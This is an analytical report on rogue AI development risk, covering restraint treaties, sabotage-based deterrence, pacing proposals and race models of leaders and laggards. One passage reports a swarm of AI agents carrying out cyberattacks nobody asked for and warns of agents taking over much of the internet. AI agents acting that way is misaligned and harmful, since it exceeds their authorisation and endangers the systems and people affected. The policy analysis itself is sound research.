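# Leading powers, lagging states and rogue AI development: who poses the larger risk, and whether open research speeds catch-up

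## The two questions and the terms they turn on

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence that anyone has built at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build it. Many researchers and officials fear that its successors could help people make biological weapons, upset the military balance between states or escape human control. Most plans for lowering those risks require states to sign a restraint agreement, a treaty to limit, slow or halt some AI development, or at least to take similar precautions without one. A single capable state that ignored the limits could undo the effort.

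Rogue AI development raises two disputed questions. The first is whether a leading power with ample resources or a state that has fallen behind is more likely to pursue it. The second is whether published research, code and trained models help a late developer catch up faster, and whether publishing less would slow it down.

Suppose a leading power signs an agreement to pause AI development and then continues in secret. It already has the chips, the staff and a frontier model, and a few months of hidden progress might put it too far ahead for its rival to catch up. Now suppose a state that is months or years behind has signed nothing. To catch up as the gap widens, it drops slow work such as safety testing and research into whether the system does what its makers intend. Both cases could lead to the same accident, but they need very different remedies. Inspectors who count chips might catch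 the leading power. The lagging state hasn't agreed to inspections, so its rivals would have to withhold chips or know-how, threaten it, or give it less reason to hurry.

As of late 2026, the United States leads in AI and China is second. A September estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put China three to six months behind, and the gap may since have grown to as many as nine. China is therefore a near laggard, a developer that is months behind the leader and has its own laboratories and chipmakers. A distant laggard lacks the means to build a frontier model at all, and nearly every other country is one for now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes a proposed US–China agreement, Scott Alexander writes that no other country can really do much with AI.

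The boundary can move, though. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other middle powers could pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, although keeping pace afterwards would probably take far more money. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a state that is far behind and then obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. On those figures, a state that was far behind could roughly catch up within a year of getting the chips.

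### Three meanings of "rogue"

People in this debate use "rogue" for at least three kinds of conduct. A state may break an agreement it has signed, refuse to sign one, or, where no agreement exists, carelessly build or release dangerous systems without the precautions its rivals take.

Treaty designers mostly have breach in mind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers that benefits both, though each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Withdrawal differs from breach because many treaties let a party leave after giving notice (Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement). A state that uses such a clause has not breached the treaty, though others may dispute its right to leave. The United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the pact against the spread of nuclear weapons, as legitimate.

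A state that refuses to sign doesn't break a promise either. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign while some states with much less capability stay out, and expects the signatories to pressure those states to join.

A state or company can be careless whether or not a treaty exists. No treaty limits frontier development today, so carelessness is the only charge anyone could fairly bring now. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage finds plenty of it among companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Firms that had sometimes delayed a model's release for months were giving outside testers only days or weeks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the point to states, arguing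 that building without regard for safety is faster and easier, so whoever is willing to do it may win the race.

Writers switch between these meanings. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "rogue" both for nations that violate a treaty and for a nation whose leader never accepted the reason for having one. A Canadian parliamentarian, in an exchange on openparliament.ca, first talks about Russia and China declining to join a treaty and then about "rogue states". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "rogue actors" in a different sense, for those whom widely available AI would help to cause a catastrophe. They treat rivalry between major states separately, as a matter of deterrence.

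How we define "rogue" can settle the argument before we look at any evidence. If it means breaching an agreement, only signatories can be rogue. No serious agreement could leave out the United States or China, so a leading power could always qualify, while a distant laggard that never signed could not. If it means refusing to sign, the laggard qualifies and the leading powers that signed do not. In this report, a rogue developer is a state, or a body it shelters, that builds or deploys dangerous AI in breach of an agreed limit or, where no such limit applies, without the precautions its rivals observe. A state that refuses to sign but is as careful as everyone else is not rogue under this definition.

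### Means, motive and the chance of being stopped

Whether a state becomes a successful rogue developer depends on whether it can build the dangerous system, whether it wants to, and whether anyone would stop it first. The chances multiply:

P(rogue success) = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(not stopped, given both)

A state with strong reasons to cheat but no chips therefore poses very little risk of this kind, as does a superpower that has the chips but no wish to cheat. The factors also affect one another, since a government that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat.

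Motive is the hardest of these to judge from outside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the usual worry about signatories, that the side that defects first gains ground in the race. But motive also depends heavily on what a government believes about the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would kill its makers along with everyone else, and that a state which understood this would have no motive to build it. They imagine a reckless state whose leaders see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A government may also want AI for other purposes. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy and are not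 trying to reach artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

The chance of being stopped depends first on detection, and large projects look hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, write that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Alexander reports that the plan's designers think they could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The designers calculate that a project using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

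Detection is only useful if someone can act on it, and strong states are much harder to punish than weak ones. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that a coalition of major powers threaten a defiant state with force, and they cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. It is hard to imagine anyone treating the United States or China that way. In a deliberately pessimistic case, Finke assumes that a great power would face only minor material penalties for cheating and that the main consequence would be damage to its reputation.

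The time available to respond can also shrink. In Gan's worked example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months because its stock of chips would have kept growing.

In the first dispute, those who worry most about leading powers emphasize means. They argue that only a state at or near the frontier can build the dangerous system soon, and that nobody is strong enough to make such a state stop. Those who worry most about laggards emphasize motive, arguing that a leader has room to be cautious while a state that expects to lose will take gambles it would otherwise refuse. They can cite *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

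### What frontier AI takes, and what openness supplies

Chips do the computation and need electricity to run. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Data is the text, code and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods of training, and better ones get more capability out of the same chips. Skilled staff are needed to make chips, data and algorithms work together.

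Among these inputs, chips are much scarcer than data or talent. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* notes that most of the data behind frontier models is already public, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The American developer Anthropic calls chips the most important ingredient, and argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in American export controls and the copying of American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in hampering those laboratories, but Brundage makes a similar point about chips. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have for adapting and running AI systems.

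"Openness" covers several practices, and each supplies something different.

| What a developer offers | What an outsider gains | What the outsider still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Algorithms, as ideas and reported results | Chips, data, and staff who can make the method work |
| Code | Algorithms in working form, which saves staff time | Chips, data, and staff to run the training |
| Weights | A finished model, with the computation and data already spent on it | Chips to run or adapt the model |
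| Paid access | The model's answers, which can serve as training data | Chips, staff, and a model of its own to train |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* explains that anyone who downloads them can customise the model and run it independently of the company that made it. Releasing weights is the only form of openness that saves the recipient from having to do the training run, so it is the closest to a transfer of computing power.

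Paid access to a stronger model is an indirect source of training data. A developer can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, The Korea Times, 2026).

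Governments and companies can open one of these channels and close another. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses an example, the "total research transparency" in Plan A. Under it, anyone could see the training code and repeat the experiments, but even the researchers would have no access to the weights.

People who want to restrict openness argue that published methods and models spare followers from doing the same work themselves, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, lists open-source releases and published techniques among the ways American firms have undermined national security. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would restrict research into more efficient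 training.

Their opponents reply that followers lack chips more than ideas, and that a capable rival would work out most methods for itself. Some people support openness even though they accept that it helps followers. Planned Obsolescence concedes that the United States would lose a huge part of its lead over China under full transparency, but argues that outsiders could then see for themselves whether companies were following safe practices.

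How much open research matters depends on which state one fears. Withholding papers does little to slow a leader, which made many of the discoveries itself. A state close behind, with good researchers but too few chips, gains most from a paper when the new method lets it do more with the chips it has. A state far behind has little use for instructions on training at a scale it cannot reach, but open weights would give it a capable model for the price of the machines to run it.

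Gan's model puts know-how and chips into a single equation for a follower's progress:

rate of progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research grows with its computing power and the capability of its models. The other term, diffusion, is the spread of knowledge from the leader, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month, about a tenth in Gan's example. For a follower six months behind, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of progress at the start, but having the leader's computing power would still cut the follower's time to catch a paused leader from 12 months to 4.4. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not measure them. The diffusion term also does not distinguish knowledge that the leader published from knowledge that leaked.

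The protection offered by a shortage of chips may also be temporary, because chips and algorithms improve every year. Alexander warns that a model which takes a city-sized data centre to train today may one day need only the hardware of a university department. Many of today's distant laggards would then have the means to build dangerous AI, partly because of published algorithms.

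## What plans for restraint assume about who would defect

Any plan to restrain AI development has to be designed with certain states in mind as likely defectors, and that choice determines whom inspectors visit, who loses access to chips and who holds a veto. Three prominent proposals differ on which states to guard against: a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, a plan that relies on major powers threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and a plan for democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allows. All three are expert arguments, and to be convincing about a likely defector, each has to show that the state could build the dangerous system and would want to.

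### A treaty led by the United States and China

The treaty is the most detailed of the three. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the most dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They share the view that superintelligence would probably be fatal, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty.

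Their draft limits how many operations anyone may use for training. It also limits how much computing power anyone may hold outside monitored sites, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10^22 operations but within those caps | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
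| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Holding linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored sites, within 120 days |

The highest cap is well under a hundredth of what the largest training runs of 2025 probably used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already exceeded it with 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a group that stayed just under the limit on chips would be very slow to train a banned model.

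Caps on computation lose their force if researchers keep finding ways to use less of it. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the caps
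- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would class each project as either controlled, meaning governments would monitor it, or banned. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

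The research ban matters most for states that are far behind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Nobody would have to report a computation that small, and 16 H100s could finish it in about three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own.

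Scher and colleagues name two threats to the treaty: countries that stay outside it, and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. They aim their chip embargo mainly at the outsiders. If anyone kept working towards superintelligence, members could try diplomacy and sanctions first, then disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. But the second estimate assumes that nobody enforces the pause globally. Under the treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, so an outsider trying to build something dangerous would first have to find another supply.

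Yudkowsky and Soares think an outsider would try to build superintelligence only if its leaders had misjudged the danger. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that North Korea flouted international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. They argue that even leaders who had misjudged superintelligence would probably hold back if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made clear that they regarded the project as a threat to their lives.

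This explains why a state might defect, but not why that state would be a laggard. Governments at the frontier can misjudge the danger too, and they have a greater stake in believing they can control what they build. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. By the book's test, the two states most able to continue development also had a motive to do so.

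The comparison with North Korea is also weaker than it looks, because a government can build a nuclear weapon and choose never to use it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence is itself the fatal step, so a state that misjudged the danger would have no later chance to hold back.

The treaty would also leave the leading powers with most of what they need to cheat. Members could keep their chips, under monitoring, so that people could go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke away could then attempt superintelligence quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if members had scrapped their chips and chip factories. They are still optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough. They also worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, so the treaty would require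 the consent of the coalition's Executive Council for any sale of chipmaking equipment between members.

That council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would approve inspections of suspected sites. Its active decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto the technical body. Read literally, these rules would let either superpower block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this by protecting each country's right to gather its own intelligence.

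An alternative text on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same caps on training but would have a new international agency run the treaty under a council of 15 states. The council could approve an inspection by majority vote, so neither superpower could block one alone. This looks better for catching a leading power that cheats, but a council of two is more likely to persuade both leading powers to sign, and the treaty would be pointless without them.

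### Threats for superpowers, denial for rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the hazardous capabilities, such as hacking, that a moratorium would rule out. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself. This objection is weaker against Scher and colleagues' treaty, which includes inspections and the threat of disruption, but it explains why a leading power might cheat.

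Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain rival states. A superpower that races to build superintelligence could lose control of the system and endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dictate to them. Its rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them.

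The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. It argues that MAIM is already the default because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

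This plan treats a leading power as the state to fear. There is a strong case that such a power has the means to defect, since few other states could attempt such a project soon. The argument that it has the motive relies on the Cold War, when people used the slogan "Better dead than Red" to say they would rather risk nuclear war than lose to an adversary. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

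The analogy makes reckless behaviour by a major power believable. It doesn't show which power would be reckless first, because a leader afraid of losing its place and a follower afraid of never catching up could both reason this way. Researchers use race models to try to separate the two cases.

A lagging state that can hold the leader back through sabotage also has less need to gamble on an unsafe system of its own. This weakens the case for fearing laggards, at least those that could seriously damage a foreign data centre. China surely could, but most distant laggards probably couldn't, and their attacks would invite retaliation that they could not match.

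Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue actors less predictable than superpowers, so they recommend denial, in which states limit what rogue actors can do instead of relying on threats to change their intentions. Sellers of advanced chips would apply for licences that named the buyer, and officials would visit to check that the chips had not been moved. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and disable themselves in forbidden countries. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and build in safeguards against malicious use.

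Most of the argument for denial concerns terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 in its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far worse with AI's help. That is a good reason to keep dangerous models away from such groups, but we can learn little from it about states that might train their own.

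Hendrycks and colleagues warn that deterrence would lose much of its value if "rogue regimes" obtained large numbers of chips, because it works only on rational actors. But they do not show that any particular regime is irrational. Their main example of how rogue states behave is North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. For a poor country under heavy sanctions, that looks like a calculated way to raise money.

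Denying a regime chips may still be good policy, because it works even when nobody can tell what the regime intends. But it is a poor guide to who would defect, because the motive is assumed and the policy is aimed only at removing the means. If denial works, a state far behind poses little danger whatever it wants, and the leading powers still have the chips.

### Slowing by no more than the lead

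Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a different state in mind, the rival just behind the leader. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, without stopping, so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet, and thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

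The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

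How far democracies could slow down depends on their lead over China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's warning that if they slow by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures Amodei supports to protect that lead: restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger defences against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

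The argument comes down to simple arithmetic:

lead after slowing = lead now − time given up + delay to the follower

The last term is zero in Amodei's limit, so if the United States is seven months ahead and gives up eight months, China ends up a month ahead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that zero. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding close behind another to save effort, and estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If learning from American models gains Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about as much time as the Americans gave up, and the lead would hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more,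 though probably not eliminate it.

These are rough estimates, and delaying public releases would not stop spies or researchers from passing on ideas. Still, it seems right that when a follower depends on the leader's work, the leader can slow down by more than Amodei's limit suggests.

Amodei's argument does not by itself show that China would be a rogue developer. China clearly has the means to continue through a voluntary American slowdown, but doing so would breach no agreement. It would be a rogue developer only if it also dropped precautions that its rivals observed, and the fear of China pulling ahead is mostly about who would hold power. Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy also casts doubt on whether China has the motive to continue, although a government's priorities could change if its companies suddenly came close to the lead.

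In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Hendrycks and colleagues would expect China to resort to sabotage. A larger lead could therefore give American companies more time for safety work while giving China more reason to attack them.

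The plan also assumes that a leader with time to spare will spend it on safety. It could just as easily use the time to get further ahead. Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and legal limits are meant to prevent that, but they depend on the American government, which would have to decide at some point that the lead was big enough.

Qian's main criticism, published in December, is that nobody has said how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that the country should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable about slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer to how far ahead was enough. Policy seems to follow the rule that a larger lead is always better, and under that rule the time to slow down may never come.

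Qian attributes this partly to a habit of treating Chinese ambitions and resources as if they were achievements. Three examples concern the inputs to AI:

- **Talent.** Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
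- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so laboratories in both countries learn from largely the same, mostly Western, internet.

This is good evidence that China could not use a short slowdown to get ahead, but it is less reassuring about a long one. In Gan's model, a follower's stock of chips keeps growing while the leader waits, so a lead that was safe for six months might not be safe for three years.

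Qian also shows only that people haven't named a sufficient lead, not that they couldn't. The arithmetic above gives a starting point. The United States would need a lead of more than six months to stay ahead through a six-month slowdown if China's progress was unaffected, and very little if China lost six months as well. Estimates of the present lead fall around the top of that range. The case for waiting for a bigger lead therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on American work and how large a safety margin the government wants.

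### What governments have accepted so far

How governments have treated actual limits gives a rough check on these expectations. The leading power has been openly reluctant to accept them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that US President Donald Trump opposed calls to slow AI development and stressed the importance of keeping the lead over China. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump said at the White House on 29 September that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A government that believes this has a strong motive to avoid limits, or to cheat on them if it thinks its rival is cheating.

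China didn't welcome Amodei's plan either. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reaction was predictable because Amodei had supported chip controls. A state is unlikely to welcome a slowdown that its rival presents as a way to stay ahead.

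At the same White House event, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to four layers of oversight. Each company will control and monitor its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor will also assess them, and an independent board committee will oversee the whole process.

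Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. None of its four layers limits the size of a training run or the speed of progress. The accord might make American companies more careful, and it says that governments may later turn its measures into law, but it contains no promise to China that the United States could break.

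The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk. In September, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported plans for a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Amodei, who wants the countries to coordinate on safety, applauded the channel.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should always keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written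 statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Without an agreed text, either side could later claim to have kept its word, and the other could not easily prove otherwise.

The United States and China, along with Google and Meta, did not sign a broader declaration that month, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Signing does not show that a country is more trustworthy than those that didn't sign, because the declaration requires very little of it.

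Both leading and lagging states in AI have voted against United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, which called for further talks on such weapons, by 166 votes to 3. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Russia is a major military power but is well behind in AI, and North Korea is one of the world's poorest and most isolated states. The United States, the leader in AI, voted for the resolution but opposed a similar one in 2025.

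A vote against talks or a refusal to sign shows that a government wants to keep its options open, but it is weaker evidence about whether that government would secretly break a limit it had accepted. Neither the United States nor China has yet accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI.

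## Formal models of whether the state ahead or the state behind takes more risk

Votes and statements do not show whether being ahead or behind makes a government more willing to take risks. Economists and political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of position with race models, which are small games in which each player decides how much safety to give up for speed. The modeller works out which choices are stable, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. The games leave out nearly everything about real governments, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, but they show what has to be true for the state behind to be more dangerous than the state ahead.

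### A race that the strongest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later researchers have extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

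A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That is worth about s − Δ to it, because its own AI would work with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back only if:

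s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without inviting a challenge, so:

winner's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If enmity fell to 0.3, the leader could be completely safe. If enmity stayed at 0.6 and the lead shrank to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise to 83 per cent.

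The second team is more reckless than the leader here. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, it could match the leader's score only by cutting its safety to 0.2. But it never wins, so its recklessness harms nobody directly. All the danger comes from the leader, which cuts corners because a capable rival is close behind. A team far enough behind has no effect, however hostile it is.

When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. In a race with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

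If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With two teams and maximum enmity, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. When capabilities are private, adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against many rivals.

These results depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. A real laggard might win by luck, or by using an inferior system before the leader has perfected a better one.

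### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race that the laggard can still win. They find that a hostile laggard close to the leader's level will cut corners on safety, while a weak or only moderately hostile one will wait. They marked their draft as preliminary, but the abstract on GovAI's website gives the same main finding.

Two states race to use a powerful technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. A round goes as follows:

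1. Each state sees both knowledge levels and decides whether to deploy now or wait.
2. A state at level 2 can deploy its newest version or an older one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only its newest version.
3. Each attempt wins the race, causes a disaster for both states or fails harmlessly. If both states deploy, the more advanced version gets the first attempt, and a coin toss settles ties.
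4. If the race is still going, each state has a small chance of moving up a level.

A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can deploy without risk and is certain to win if it gets an attempt. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. This is the scale Armstrong and colleagues used, shifted down by one.

Waiting makes a state's own technology safer but gives its rival time to win. That risk is greater for the laggard, because the leader is closer to mastering the technology. Whether the laggard gambles depends mostly on enmity multiplied by what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance. This is the chance that one attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, either in a win or in a disaster.

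In the paper's main numerical example, a state's newest version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and an older version has a 1 per cent chance. The newest level-2 version fails harmlessly 75 per cent of the time, and a state has a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level each round. These settings only make sense if low-tech performance is between 0.11 and 0.15. The table uses 0.14 and compares three pairs of states that differ only in enmity. The paper maps which position is riskier, and the percentages follow from the model's rules.

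| Enmity | Enmity × 0.14 | What the laggard does | Risk of disaster with one state behind | Risk of disaster in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits for mastery, as the leader does | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | Waits until it catches up | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.133 | Deploys immediately | 41% | 6.8% |

No state deploys early while the product is below 0.02, twice the disaster risk of the older version. If two tied states both wait, each loses half the time, so deploying early is worthwhile only if half the product exceeds 0.01.

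Once the product exceeds 0.02, a tie is riskier than a gap until the product reaches a second boundary, where the laggard starts to gamble. The paper proves that this boundary lies between 0.02 and 0.15. With these settings it is about 0.11, roughly the laggard's own risk of disaster. An attempt gives the laggard an 11 per cent chance of disaster and a 14 per cent chance of ending a race it would otherwise probably lose.

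In this example, whether the states are tied hardly affects the risk at moderate enmity. But once the laggard gambles, the risk is about six times as high as in a tie, because the laggard is using technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version with a 1 per cent risk.

But the laggard must be extremely hostile to take the risk. Its attempt has only a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster, so it goes ahead only if enmity is about 0.8 or more, meaning that it considers the rival's victory at least four-fifths as bad as a catastrophe that ruins both. Few governments have ever faced a rival whose victory would be that bad, though some leaders may believe they do.

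Better technology can substitute for some of that hostility. In another of the paper's examples, a level-1 attempt ends the race half the time. The laggard then gambles at an enmity of only 0.3, provided that its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. The laggard's decision therefore depends on both hostility and capability. A distant laggard with nothing effective to deploy stays out of the race even if it hates the leader, and a capable ally has no reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might.

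### What rivals know about each other

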